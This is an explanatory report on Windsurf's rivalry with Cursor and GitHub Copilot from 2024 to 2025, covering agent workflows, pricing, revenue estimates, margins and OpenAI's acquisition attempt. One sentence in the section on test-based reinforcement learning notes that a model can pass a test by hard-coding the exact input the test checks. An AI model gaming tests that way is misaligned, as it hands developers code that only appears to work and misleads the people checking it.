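# Windsurf in the AI coding assistant race against Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2024–2025

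## How Codeium became Windsurf, and what it sold against Copilot and Cursor

Windsurf is a code editor with built-in AI models. Developers use a code editor, or IDE (integrated development environment), to write, run and debug code. The company behind Windsurf started in 2021, launched the editor in November 2024 and changed its own name from Codeium to Windsurf in April 2025. Its main rivals were GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Cursor, from the start-up Anysphere. OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf in May 2025, but the deal never closed. Another AI company, Cognition, announced its purchase of Windsurf in July 2025 and renamed the editor Devin Desktop in June 2026. Cognition now hosts the old Codeium blog under its own name, so the posts from 2024 and early 2025 are Codeium's account of its own products.

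### From a plug-in to an editor

Copilot came first. GitHub (2021) released it as a technical preview in June 2021, running on Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on a large amount of public source code. (OpenAI's 2025 coding agent, also called Codex, is a different product.) The early Copilot was an autocomplete tool. As the developer typed, the model read the nearby code and suggested the rest of the line or a whole function, and the developer could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Copilot was a plug-in, also called an extension, so developers could keep using their familiar editor.

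Codeium began as Exafunction, which helped other firms run AI models efficiently on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for such models. Varun Mohan, the chief executive, started Exafunction in 2021 after leading a deep-learning infrastructure team at Nuro, a maker of driverless delivery vehicles. In a 2023 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Mohan said the company had come to manage more than 10,000 GPUs for self-driving and robotics companies. He expected generative models to take over most of the GPU workload, and thought they would be most valuable in the short term for coding. The company became Codeium in 2022 and released its first plug-in as a beta that October, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm.

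Unlike Copilot, the plug-in was free for individuals. The company explained in Cognition's *How is Codeium Free?* that it served its own models at far lower cost than a rival paying for someone else's, and that individual users would recommend the product to their employers. Employers paid for features that matter little to a lone developer, such as audit logs, access controls and installation on their own servers. Mohan told Software Engineering Daily that self-hosting customers could also have the model tuned on their private code. The company did not add a paid tier for individuals until September 2024.

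In 2023, Mohan held two views that the company later acted against. He thought developers rarely change editors, so Codeium supported many, including Eclipse and Xcode. He also thought AI was "quite far" from writing complete multi-file changes without help. He judged a product by its speed, its quality and how easily the user could correct it. Autocomplete did well because a bad suggestion takes one keystroke to dismiss. A change across many files would lose the developer's trust if a couple of the files were wrong.

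Fifteen months later the company launched its own editor with a built-in multi-file agent. Cognition's *Innovation, not Productivity*, written about a month after the launch, gives three technical reasons. The company had built a new code search system, Riptide. It had learned to infer what a developer was trying to do from recent edits, file navigation and terminal commands. Outside models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had also become much better at reasoning about code. A plug-in could no longer show all this, because editors limit what plug-ins can display and what information they can read. So Codeium forked Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's open-source editor, copying its code and modifying it.

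When Codeium launched Windsurf, Cursor was already selling an AI editor built on the same VS Code base. Cursor had launched in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025). Windsurf's launch post of 13 November 2024, Cognition's *Windsurf Launch* (2024), acknowledges the jokes about companies forking VS Code and calls Windsurf the "first agentic IDE". If it was the first, it preceded Cursor's agent by only eleven days, since Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024) dates an early version of that agent to 24 November.

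Codeium renamed itself after its product, Windsurf, in April 2025, according to Cognition's *Changelist* (2025). Cognition's *The Next Chapter* explains that most people already knew the company as Windsurf, and Neowin's *Codeium is now Windsurf, launches Windsurf plugin for JetBrains to reach enterprises* adds that people kept misspelling the old name. The company kept its old extensions under the name Windsurf Plugin.

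### One request, step by step

A coding agent is a model that works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and checking the results until a task is done. Windsurf's agent was called Cascade. Suppose a developer wants to rename a function that appears in twelve files.

With autocomplete alone, the developer changes the definition, opens the other eleven files in turn and accepts or types each correction. Newer versions shortened this. Codeium's Supercomplete and Cursor's Tab both predicted the next edit, where the early Copilot had only predicted the next text. The developer still had to steer through the files and run the tests. (Most editors also have an ordinary rename command, with no AI in it, that handles the code itself. An agent helps more with what that command can miss, such as the old name in a configuration file or in a page of documentation.)

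An agent takes the whole request in one sentence and goes through roughly these steps:

1. Indexing happens before the request. The tool cuts the project into snippets and prepares them for search, commonly by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for snippets with similar meaning. Cursor indexed projects and let developers exclude files. Codeium had used embedding search since its plug-in days.

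2. The agent then retrieves the relevant parts. A plain text search for the old name finds most of the twelve files, and Cascade had that tool. It also had Riptide, which skipped embeddings and had a specially trained model score how relevant each snippet was to the query, with thousands of these calls running in parallel on hundreds of GPUs. Codeium claimed three times the accuracy of the best embedding systems but described no test that an outsider could repeat. Cursor's agent likewise chose its own files to read.

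3. The tool sends the request and the retrieved code to a large general model, which plans the change. For Cascade this usually meant Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Cascade also took account of what the developer had just done by hand, so someone who had already renamed the definition had less to explain. This was Windsurf's most distinctive idea, though Cursor gave its agent a tool for seeing recent changes in version 0.45, in early 2025.

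4. The model's answer has to become exact edits in twelve files. Cursor trained its own "apply" model for this. Copilot had a similar arrangement in a feature called Copilot Edits, where the model the user had picked drafted the changes and a second, faster system wrote them into the files. Windsurf added a review bar for stepping through the changes and accepting or rejecting each one.

5. The agent runs the tests. Cascade could execute code. Cursor's agent could run terminal commands and read whether they had succeeded, and a setting called Yolo Mode let it do so without asking first.

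6. Suppose one test fails because it still looks for the old name. The agent reads the error, returns to step 3 with the new information, edits again and reruns the test. Cascade and Cursor's agent both also repaired errors flagged by a linter, a program that checks code without running it.

Cursor made its agent the default mode in version 0.46, according to its release notes, *Agent is ready and UI refresh*. GitHub followed a little later, putting Copilot's agent mode into preview in February 2025. At first it was available only in a test version of VS Code, and it asked the user before running terminal commands. By March it could run build tasks by itself, though an administrator had to opt in before anyone on a company plan could use it (GitHub, 2025).

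Codeium and Anysphere mostly bought step 3 from outside, and they paid for it again with every repair. The models came from AI labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two start-ups built much of the rest themselves, including autocomplete and the search and editing systems. Both were therefore reselling much the same models and competing on the software they built around them.

### What the request cost, and who paid

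Codeium badly underestimated how much people would use Cascade. It had planned a limit of 1,000 "steps" a month, which nobody on its staff had come close to in testing, but many developers reached it within days. The company stopped enforcing the limit, covered the extra cost for a few weeks, and then introduced credits. Cognition's *Plans and Pricing Updates* identifies third-party models as the expensive part. The $15-a-month Pro subscription now included 500 credits for prompts and 1,500 for the agent's actions.

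Suppose Cascade handles the renaming request with one search, twelve edits, a test run, a repair and a second test run. That uses one prompt credit and sixteen action credits, so the action credits run out after 93 such requests, with more than 400 prompt credits unused. In April 2025 the company stopped charging for actions, as Cognition's *An Update to Our Pricing* explains, and the same $15 then paid for 500 requests of any length. This was much better for customers, but it moved the cost of long loops onto Windsurf just as newer models were raising the average from about three actions per prompt to about four.

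Cursor had a comparable arrangement. According to Cursor's *Plans & Usage*, the Pro plan included 500 "fast" requests a month and unlimited slower ones. The agent stopped after 25 actions, and pressing "continue" counted as a new request. At list price, a request cost about 4 cents on Cursor and 3 cents on Windsurf.

Three financial terms matter for comparing these companies. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription revenue scaled up to a year. A company with 1,000 subscribers at $15 a month takes in $15,000 a month, so its ARR is $180,000, even if most of them joined last week and leave next month. Revenue run rate scales up any recent period's revenue and may include usage fees. If the same subscribers also bought $5,000 of extra credits that month, the run rate is $240,000. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, which for these products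 is mostly payment for running models:

gross margin = (revenue − direct cost) ÷ revenue

If a company spends $25,000 on model use to earn $20,000 of revenue in a month, its gross margin is −25%, and each new customer like the existing ones adds to the loss. Windsurf had this problem, and the research firm Sacra describes its margins as "materially negative".

Codeium also had to worry about supply. It had direct model access, meaning it bought capacity from the lab that makes the model rather than through a cloud reseller or with the user's own key (a code that bills usage to the user's account). Buying directly brought discounts but made Codeium dependent on the lab, and within weeks of the launch Codeium reported that it kept hitting capacity limits at Anthropic.

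### The three products in early 2025

The Copilot prices below come from Visual Studio Magazine's *Compare New GitHub Copilot Free Plan for Visual Studio/VS Code* (2024), and the Cursor prices come from an older version of Cursor's *Pricing* page. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting Cursor's explanation in *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025), confirms that the $20 plan kept its 500-request limit until June 2025.

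| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, per month | Free; Pro $10 | Free; Pro $20 | Free; Pro $15; Pro Ultimate $60 (until April 2025) |
| Company, per user per month | Business $19; Enterprise $39 | Business $40 | Teams $35, then $30 from April 2025; Enterprise $60 from April 2025 |
| General models on offer | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and V3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fallback called Cascade Base |
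| Editors | VS Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains; agent mode in VS Code only | Its own | Its own, plus plug-ins for many others; Cascade on JetBrains from April 2025 |
| Hosting | GitHub's cloud | Anysphere's cloud, with a privacy mode | Its own cloud, a hybrid, or the customer's servers |
| Main route to the customer | Built into VS Code; company seats | Individual sign-up | Free individual use, then a sales team |

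Copilot was the cheapest and by far the easiest to find. From December 2024, anyone with a GitHub account could turn on a free version inside VS Code without a credit card (Holland, 2024, *Announcing a free GitHub Copilot for VS Code*). Cursor charged individuals twice as much as Copilot and marketed itself mainly as better to use.

Windsurf's price was between Copilot's and Cursor's, but its business was different from Cursor's. Codeium told users that it did not aim to profit from individuals, because its enterprise arm was "highly profitable" and had reached eight figures of annual recurring revenue (at least $10 million) in under a year. Its named customers included JPMorgan Chase, Dell, Anduril and Zillow. Such buyers ask about security before features. Codeium had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, a common requirement for business software in which an outside firm checks a vendor's security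 controls over a period of time. FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, is much rarer, and Cognition claimed that Windsurf was the only AI developer tool to have it. Guidance from the British environment department, Defra, since withdrawn, listed five ways to deploy Windsurf, from the ordinary US cloud to a full installation on the customer's own infrastructure.

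The approval that Codeium announced in March 2025 covered only the plug-ins, though the company planned to extend it to the Windsurf editor. At launch, Codeium had also held the editor back from enterprise customers until it was stable at scale. So in early 2025 the editor was drawing attention to Codeium, but the company had won over its most security-conscious customers with the plug-ins. Self-hosting had been simple to offer when Codeium owned every model in the plug-in, but it is harder to offer with an agent that relies on Claude.

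### Why switching was easy

Mohan was probably right that few Emacs users would ever move to VS Code. Forking VS Code avoided this problem for VS Code users, who found nearly the same program in Windsurf or Cursor, with the same layout and shortcuts. Extensions mostly worked in both. Real Python's *Devin Desktop*, which describes Windsurf under its 2026 name, says the editor can import settings, keybindings and themes from VS Code or Cursor during set-up. Users don't need to move their code, because it sits in ordinary folders that any editor can open. Individual subscriptions ran month to month, at $15 or $20.

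A developer who switched lost a few things, such as past conversations with the agent and project instructions written in Cursor's own format. Switching was harder for companies, which had to consider security reviews, staff training and sometimes an annual contract. An individual could try the other editor in an afternoon at most and go back just as quickly. The shared base let Windsurf take users from Cursor within weeks of its launch, but it also made it easy for those users to leave.

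## Windsurf's revenue and users compared with Cursor's and Copilot's

In July 2025 Windsurf's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was about a sixth of Cursor's, compared with a third based on the figures circulating that April. Windsurf and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, were private companies that did not publish accounts, so the numbers come from announcements, research firms' estimates and unnamed sources in news reports, and some of them conflict.

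### Annual recurring revenue

The usual revenue figures for the winter of 2024–25 are Sacra's estimates. Asplund's *Why OpenAI wants Windsurf* puts Windsurf's revenue at $12 million at the end of 2024 and $40 million in February 2025. The estimates for Cursor are $100 million at the end of 2024 and $200 million in March 2025.

The April figures are less well sourced. Contrary Research puts Windsurf's revenue at $100 million, a figure TechCrunch got from unnamed sources. Tech Edition's *Why OpenAI chose Windsurf after Cursor said no to being bought* puts Cursor's revenue at about $300 million and doubling roughly every two months, according to people close to Anysphere.

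Plushcap's *Series C and Scale* summarises a June post in which Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, announced more than $500 million in revenue. When Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf on 14 July, its chief executive, Scott Wu, put Windsurf's revenue at $82 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025).

| Date | Windsurf ARR | Origin | Cursor ARR | Origin | Windsurf as a share of Cursor |
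|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | At least $10M, enterprise only | Company: Codeium | | | |
| End of 2024 | $12M | Estimate: Asplund | $100M | Estimate: Asplund | 12% |
| February and March 2025 | $40M (February) | Estimate: Asplund | $200M (March) | Estimate: Asplund | 20% |
| April 2025 | $100M | Unnamed sources, via Contrary Research | About $300M | Unnamed sources, via Tech Edition | 33% |
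| June and July 2025 | $82M (July) | Buyer, via SiliconANGLE | Over $500M (June) | Company, via Plushcap | 16% |

The dates in a row don't always match, and growth was fast enough that a one-month gap affects the comparison. If Cursor grew at a steady rate from the end of December to the end of March, it had about $160 million at the end of February, and Windsurf's share then was a quarter. The 16% for the summer is probably slightly too high, since Cursor had another month to grow.

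Windsurf doubled its ARR between February and July, growing about 15% a month. Cursor went from $200 million to $500 million in three months, or about 36% a month, so Windsurf was falling behind Cursor despite growing very quickly. Windsurf also had slightly more ARR than its buyer, Cognition, if Sacra's *Cognition* is right that the company's own agent, Devin, had $73 million in June.

Copilot started this period well ahead of Windsurf and Cursor. Sacra's *Codeium* puts it at about 1.8 million paying users and $400 million of ARR in late 2024, 33 times Windsurf's estimated ARR and four times Cursor's. The two Copilot figures are reasonably consistent with each other. They imply about $18.50 per paying user per month, just under the $19 price of a Business seat, as one would expect if companies bought most of the seats.

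The $12 million estimate for Windsurf looks low. Codeium announced in August 2024 that its enterprise product alone had reached eight figures, after growing by more than 500% since early that year. If total ARR was only $12 million in December, enterprise sales had almost stopped growing in the autumn, and everything else brought in at most $2 million, equivalent to about 11,000 people paying $15 a month. That's possible, but a somewhat higher figure seems more likely, which would make the growth in early 2025 less steep than the table suggests.

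### The $100 million and the $82 million

If Windsurf's ARR figures of $100 million in April and $82 million in July are both correct and use the same definition, the company lost almost a fifth of its revenue in three months.

Suppose total ARR did fall from $100 million in April to $82 million in July. Jeff Wang, who became interim chief executive in July, told staff that month in a note Cognition published that enterprise revenue was doubling every quarter. If enterprise ARR doubled from only $10 million to $20 million, ARR from the rest of the business must have fallen from $90 million to $62 million, or by almost a third. If enterprise ARR started at a more plausible $25 million, the rest fell from $75 million to $32 million, or by more than half.

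Some revenue may well have gone. Windsurf had cut its Teams price and dropped its $60 individual plan in April. In June it disclosed that Anthropic had sharply reduced its supply of Claude models, as The American Bazaar reports, and anyone who mainly wanted Claude could get it in Cursor. Enterprise customers were less likely to leave. Contrary Research reports that, as of August 2024, Codeium had kept all of them and that contract value from existing customers had grown by 20% over a year. But losing a third to a half of all other revenue in one quarter would be a collapse, and Wang described the company's momentum as "insane". (Wang was trying to steady a staff that had just lost its founders, so this is weak evidence.)

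The definitions may also have differed. The April number could be a revenue run rate that included extra credits, which Windsurf sold at $10 for 250, or it could include signed contracts that customers had not yet started paying for. Either would make an accurate figure larger than subscription revenue.

The April number may also have been wrong. It appeared while Windsurf was discussing a sale, when people close to the company had reason to present a target or projection as a current figure. *OpenAI in Talks to Buy Windsurf for $3 Billion*, an article from the same month, still gave $40 million.

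The $82 million figure has the best source, because it came from Wu, an executive at Cognition, the buyer, and buyers normally see the seller's books. But Cognition had little time to examine Windsurf's books, since it announced the deal three days after Google hired Windsurf's founders. It also had a strong reason to make its purchase look good, so Wu is unlikely to have understated the figure. Sacra lists $82 million as its own estimate for July, but this is probably Cognition's number repeated and shouldn't count as a second source.

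If Windsurf's ARR grew steadily from $40 million in February to $82 million in July, it was about $53 million in April. That would have been 18% of Cursor's ARR, so the ratio would not have surged to a third, as it appeared to. A better guess is that Windsurf's ARR was 15% to 25% of Cursor's in the first half of 2025.

Wang's claim that enterprise ARR was "doubling every quarter" can only describe the most recent quarters. If enterprise ARR had doubled every three months from $10 million in August 2024, it would have passed $125 million by July 2025, well above the company's total ARR.

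### Users and customers

User counts are harder to compare than revenue because each company picks its own definition. Registered users are everyone who ever opened an account. Active users have used the product within a recent period, often a month. Daily users use it on a typical day, and paying users are the only ones who bring in revenue.

Most of Windsurf's counts are of the first two kinds, and they include people who used only the free plug-in:

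- Kleiner Perkins' *Codeium*, written by one of the company's investors around its January 2024 funding round, gives more than 300,000 free users.
- Codeium claimed more than 700,000 active developers in August 2024, without saying over what period.
- Sacra gives 800,000 active developers for early 2025.
- Contrary Research gives more than a million developers by April 2025. It describes them as people the free product had attracted, so this is probably a count of registrations.

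More than 10,000 people signed up for the Windsurf editor in its first two days, and hundreds of thousands did within weeks, according to Contrary Research. Signing up is free, though, and many of these people may have tried it only once.

Daily active users are the only measure available for both start-ups. Wang claimed "hundreds of thousands" for Windsurf in July 2025. Verdict reports that Anysphere claimed more than a million for Cursor, the same figure Bloomberg had published in March. Because "hundreds of thousands" is vague, Windsurf could have had anything from a fifth of Cursor's daily users to nearly as many, or a smaller share if Cursor's number had grown since March.

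Revenue puts a rough ceiling on the number of paying subscribers. If all of Windsurf's $82 million had come from Pro subscriptions at $15 a month, it would have had about 456,000 subscribers. The real number was probably much lower, because companies paid $30 or $60 per seat. The same calculation for Cursor, with $500 million in revenue and a $20 plan, gives a ceiling of about 2.1 million.

Copilot's 1.8 million paying users in late 2024 were therefore about four times the most Windsurf could have had the following summer. Contrary Research also reports 28 million "active developers" for Copilot in January 2025, which is hard to believe only a month after the free version arrived. The figure may describe GitHub as a whole.

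Published counts of Windsurf's business customers probably use different definitions. Maginative's *Codeium Raises $150 Million in Series C Round, Hits $1.25 Billion Valuation* gives more than 1,000 enterprise customers in 2024, while *Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal* gives at least 350 in July 2025. Windsurf is unlikely to have lost two thirds of its customers while its enterprise revenue was doubling. The larger number probably covers any business with a paid plan, including a five-person start-up, and the smaller one covers companies with an enterprise contract. Sacra's wording supports this, since it refers to 1,000 "businesses" and, separately, 350 "enterprise customers". Codeium's own press release for the 2024 funding round named customers but gave no total.

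Revenue also suggests that the count of 1,000 customers uses a looser definition than the count of 350. If enterprise ARR was near $10 million in August 2024, 1,000 customers would have paid an average of about $10,000 a year each, a small contract for a company like Dell. In a later press release, Windsurf claimed more than 100 enterprise customers in Germany alone. That would be over a quarter of the worldwide 350, so the German count probably uses the looser definition too.

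Windsurf spent a lot of its money on selling to companies. By April 2025, about half of its roughly 160 employees worked in sales and related jobs, according to Contrary Research. Cursor reached large companies with little spending on sales, through individual developers who already used it. Anysphere said in June that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor, though this could presumably include companies with only a few subscribers.

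### What developers told the surveys

The large developer surveys of 2025 are a useful check because neither Windsurf nor Anysphere ran them. In the biggest, *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 26,143 people answered a question about which editors and AI coding tools they had used regularly over the past year. They could choose more than one. Windsurf had been used by 5% and Cursor by 18%, or roughly 1,300 people against 4,700.

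By that measure, Windsurf had a little over a quarter of Cursor's users. This is consistent with Windsurf having 15% to 25% of Cursor's revenue and a cheaper subscription, but less consistent with the idea that it had nearly as many daily users. The sample is large enough that chance matters little, but respondents chose to take part, and visitors to a programming site may try new tools more than most developers do. The question could also have missed people who used Windsurf's plug-in inside another editor and ticked only that editor. It is a poor measure of Copilot use because Copilot is mostly used inside editors that are listed under their own names.

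On the same question, 41.8% of people who had used Windsurf wanted to keep using it, compared with 46.7% for Cursor and 62.6% for ordinary VS Code. Only 4.3% of all respondents wanted to use Windsurf in the next year, and about half of those were existing users. Far fewer newcomers wanted to try Windsurf than Cursor.

JetBrains, which makes rival code editors, surveyed 24,534 developers in 2025. Based on that survey, JetBrains' *The Most Popular AI Tools* (2026) lists Windsurf among the five most popular assistants, with Copilot, JetBrains' own AI Assistant, Cursor and Tabnine. JetBrains recruited some respondents through its own channels (*Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology*, 2025), so its customers are probably over-represented. That may have helped Windsurf, whose plug-in worked in JetBrains editors, while Cursor required people to switch editors.

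The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), a newsletter for software engineers, found that its readers at small companies were more likely to use Cursor, Windsurf and other new AI editors, while large companies favoured Copilot. This is slightly at odds with Windsurf's claim to be the enterprise choice. One explanation is that its large customers mostly used the plug-ins, which had the security approvals, while the editor spread among individuals and start-ups much as Cursor did.

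### What the revenue was worth

ARR doesn't include the cost of serving customers. Extra use costs most software companies almost nothing, so they can ignore their heaviest users. Windsurf and Cursor had to watch theirs closely because the companies' model bills rose with use, while subscription prices didn't.

In June 2025 Cursor's maker, Anysphere, replaced its allowance of 500 requests with $20 of model use at the AI labs' list prices. According to Simplify, a job board that profiles companies, this bought roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or about 9 cents each. Cursor had previously charged 4 cents per request, and Windsurf was charging 3.

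Ten Windsurf Pro subscribers pay a total of $150 a month. If eight of them send 50 requests each and two use their full 500, the requests cost about $124 at Cursor's 9 cents per request, and the gross margin is 17%. If one of the eight light users starts using the full 500, the cost rises to $164 and the margin drops to about −10%, but ARR stays the same.

These are not Windsurf's actual costs, because it got discounts by buying directly from labs, and many requests were shorter or went to cheaper models. But the people most willing to pay for a coding agent are often those who use it most, and everyone had more reason to use agents as they improved.

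Other AI coding companies also had thin or negative margins. Muppidi reports in *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* that Replit, which sells a browser-based coding tool, increased its annualised revenue from $2 million in August 2024 to $144 million in July 2025. Its gross margin moved between −14% and 36% during 2025 as its model costs rose. Cursor's margin was still about −20% in 2026, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. At that margin, Windsurf would have spent about $98 million a year serving the customers who provided its $82 million of ARR, not including pay for its 250 employees.

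Codeium's earlier claim that its enterprise business was highly profitable could still have been true in 2024, because autocomplete ran on the company's own small models and customers who hosted the product themselves paid for the hardware.

Windsurf and Anysphere both tried to lower their costs after agents raised them. Anysphere passed more of the cost to customers, some of whom used up their new allowance after a few prompts. Its chief executive apologised for communicating the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. Windsurf kept its fixed number of requests and limited free users to five prompt credits a month, while leaving autocomplete unlimited. It also trained its own family of models, SWE-1, partly to reduce what it paid the AI labs. SWE-1 could save money only on requests that developers were willing to send to it, and many developers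 had come to Windsurf to use Claude.

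## Why AI labs wanted coding tools, and why OpenAI turned from Cursor to Windsurf

Windsurf and Cursor already passed much of their revenue to the AI labs whose models they used. A lab that bought one of them would take on a business with poor margins and start competing with its own customers. OpenAI was still willing to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf in 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Windsurf would comment when Bloomberg reported the agreement, according to Verdict, so most explanations of OpenAI's motives come from analysts.

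### Subscriptions and the default model

A lab can charge other companies for each token (a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word) that its models process. Competition keeps pushing that price down, because a company like Anysphere can send its requests to whichever lab is better or cheaper. OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2.50 for GPT-4o by late 2024, while subscription prices have held up better.

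Asplund therefore saw the Windsurf bid as part of a shift from selling access to models to selling finished products. In *OpenAI Windsurf Acquisition Sends Shot Heard Around the AI World*, Ashley and Patience (2025) similarly argued that OpenAI had recognised that selling models alone might not cover its enormous computing bills.

But a lab doesn't always earn more by owning the subscription. Suppose a Windsurf subscriber pays $15 a month and uses OpenAI models that cost Windsurf $18 but cost OpenAI only $9 to run. OpenAI makes $9 as a supplier but would make only $6 as Windsurf's owner, because it would collect the $15 subscription instead of the $18. It would do better to let Windsurf's investors cover the $3 loss. If the subscriber uses Claude instead, OpenAI makes nothing as an outsider, but it would make $6 if it bought Windsurf and persuaded the subscriber to switch to OpenAI models.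 On these made-up but plausible numbers, the purchase makes sense mainly as a way to win developers from Anthropic.

OpenAI had reason to want coding tools. Cursor became popular in 2024 by using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *OpenAI looked at buying Cursor creator*, an April 2025 CNBC article carried by NBC Connecticut. In February 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for directing AI to write code, in a post that mentioned Cursor and Sonnet but no OpenAI model.

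The owner of an editor chooses its default model, and can also charge less for its own models and design the agent around them. Asplund suggested that OpenAI could include Windsurf in ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month) and ChatGPT Pro ($200), giving existing subscribers an editor at no extra cost. Sacra's *OpenAI's Move to Own IDEs* makes the same argument about default distribution.

This would have worked less well on people who had come to Windsurf for Claude, because they could easily move to Cursor. Ashley and Patience reported that developers were already debating online whether Windsurf would stay neutral among the labs.

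Later events confirmed that an editor's owner affects which models it can offer. Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply of Claude in June 2025, while the OpenAI deal was pending. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying the editor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. By then SpaceX had absorbed the AI lab xAI, and Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies, not competition, as its reason. Still, a lab that buys an editor risks losing access to its rivals' models, and Windsurf relied on Claude more than most editors did.

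### Training on developers' edits

Asplund also argued that OpenAI wanted Windsurf's data. According to Asplund, Windsurf handled more than 100 billion tokens of code edits a day. OpenAI could use these edits for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and then buy less data from suppliers such as Scale. Asplund cited nobody at OpenAI for this.

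An editor can record the developer's request, the code the model saw, the edit it proposed and what the developer did next. Suppose an agent makes a payment function try again after a failure. The developer keeps the change but adds a check so that no customer pays twice. A lab could use that record in several ways:

- It could train the model to imitate the corrected code when it sees a similar request.
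- It could pair the agent's version with the developer's version and train a separate "reward model" to give the developer's version a higher score. The lab would then train the coding model to produce edits that score well.
- It could simply reward edits that developers accept and penalise those they reject. This is cheaper, but it doesn't tell the model what was wrong.

The usual formula for training a reward model on pairs is:

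P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Developers produce such records while working on real projects, and many of them know more about the code than a hired labeller would. But the records are noisy. People accept edits without reading them, or reject a good edit because they have changed their minds about the feature. A lab would learn more by checking whether the accepted code was still there a week later.

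The data was also less plentiful than the figure of 100 billion tokens suggests. If Windsurf had 900,000 daily users, the top of the range it claimed, they would have averaged about 110,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novel. Most of those tokens must have been code that the models read or wrote, and far fewer would have recorded a developer's decision. Some of the most valuable code would also have been off limits, because Windsurf's most cautious customers ran the product on their own servers.

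### Tasks that tests can check

Labs can also train coding models without human judgement. In reinforcement learning on code, the model tries the same task several times, and a program runs tests on each attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts that average from each score, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the passing attempts.

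Few other kinds of office work can be checked as easily and objectively as coding. When OpenAI released its Codex agent in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. VentureBeat describes that model as a fine-tuned version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model.

This gives a lab good reason to work on coding but only weak reason to buy an editor, because public code already includes huge numbers of programs with tests, and a lab can write more. An editor would mainly show the lab what developers ask for and where code that passes its tests still falls short. For example, a model can pass a test by writing a special case for the exact input the test checks, which a developer would probably notice and correct.

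### Faster AI research

Labs employ a lot of programmers, so a better coding agent could help them build their next model sooner. That model might then be a better programmer, and so on. When Google hired Windsurf's founders in July 2025, its spokesperson said they would help "advance our work in agentic coding" but didn't mention speeding up AI research (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*).

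The possible speed-up depends on how much of the research is programming. Suppose programming takes 40% of a project's time, and the rest goes on waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the programming five times faster, the project takes 68% of its original time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming were instant, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

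Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved.

This happened even though AI was producing more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

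In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes the interview to the Financial Times. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

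The two statements may both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. AI could have contributed a lot to progress while the pace stayed the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting AI help with any part of the work. The October finding is better evidence about speed because the lab was assessing its whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining its recent success to a newspaper.

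OpenAI could hardly have expected Windsurf to speed up its research much in 2025, when agents were far weaker. It also could have given its researchers a coding agent without buying a company that sold one.

### OpenAI's approaches to Anysphere and Windsurf

OpenAI's Startup Fund had already invested in Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI approached Anysphere about a deal in 2024. It tried again in early 2025, when Cursor's popularity was rising again, and one of the two people said those talks also made little progress. OpenAI met with more than 20 AI coding companies, according to a person familiar with the search.

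Windsurf was trying to raise money at the time. According to Garfinkle, TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that investors were discussing a $2.85 billion valuation, up from $1.25 billion in August 2024. OpenAI's offer was only about 5% above what investors seemed ready to accept, but it was 2.4 times the company's value eight months earlier.

Bloomberg broke the news of the Windsurf talks in mid-April, and CNBC followed with its own report. On 5 May, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had agreed to pay about $3 billion but that the deal had not closed (*OpenAI agrees to buy AI coding assistant Windsurf for $3 bln*, 2025). Ashley and Patience wrote that OpenAI had "announced" the agreement, but this seems to be a mistake. ITPro's *OpenAI is closing in on its biggest acquisition to date* attributes the lack of an announcement to the deal still being open.

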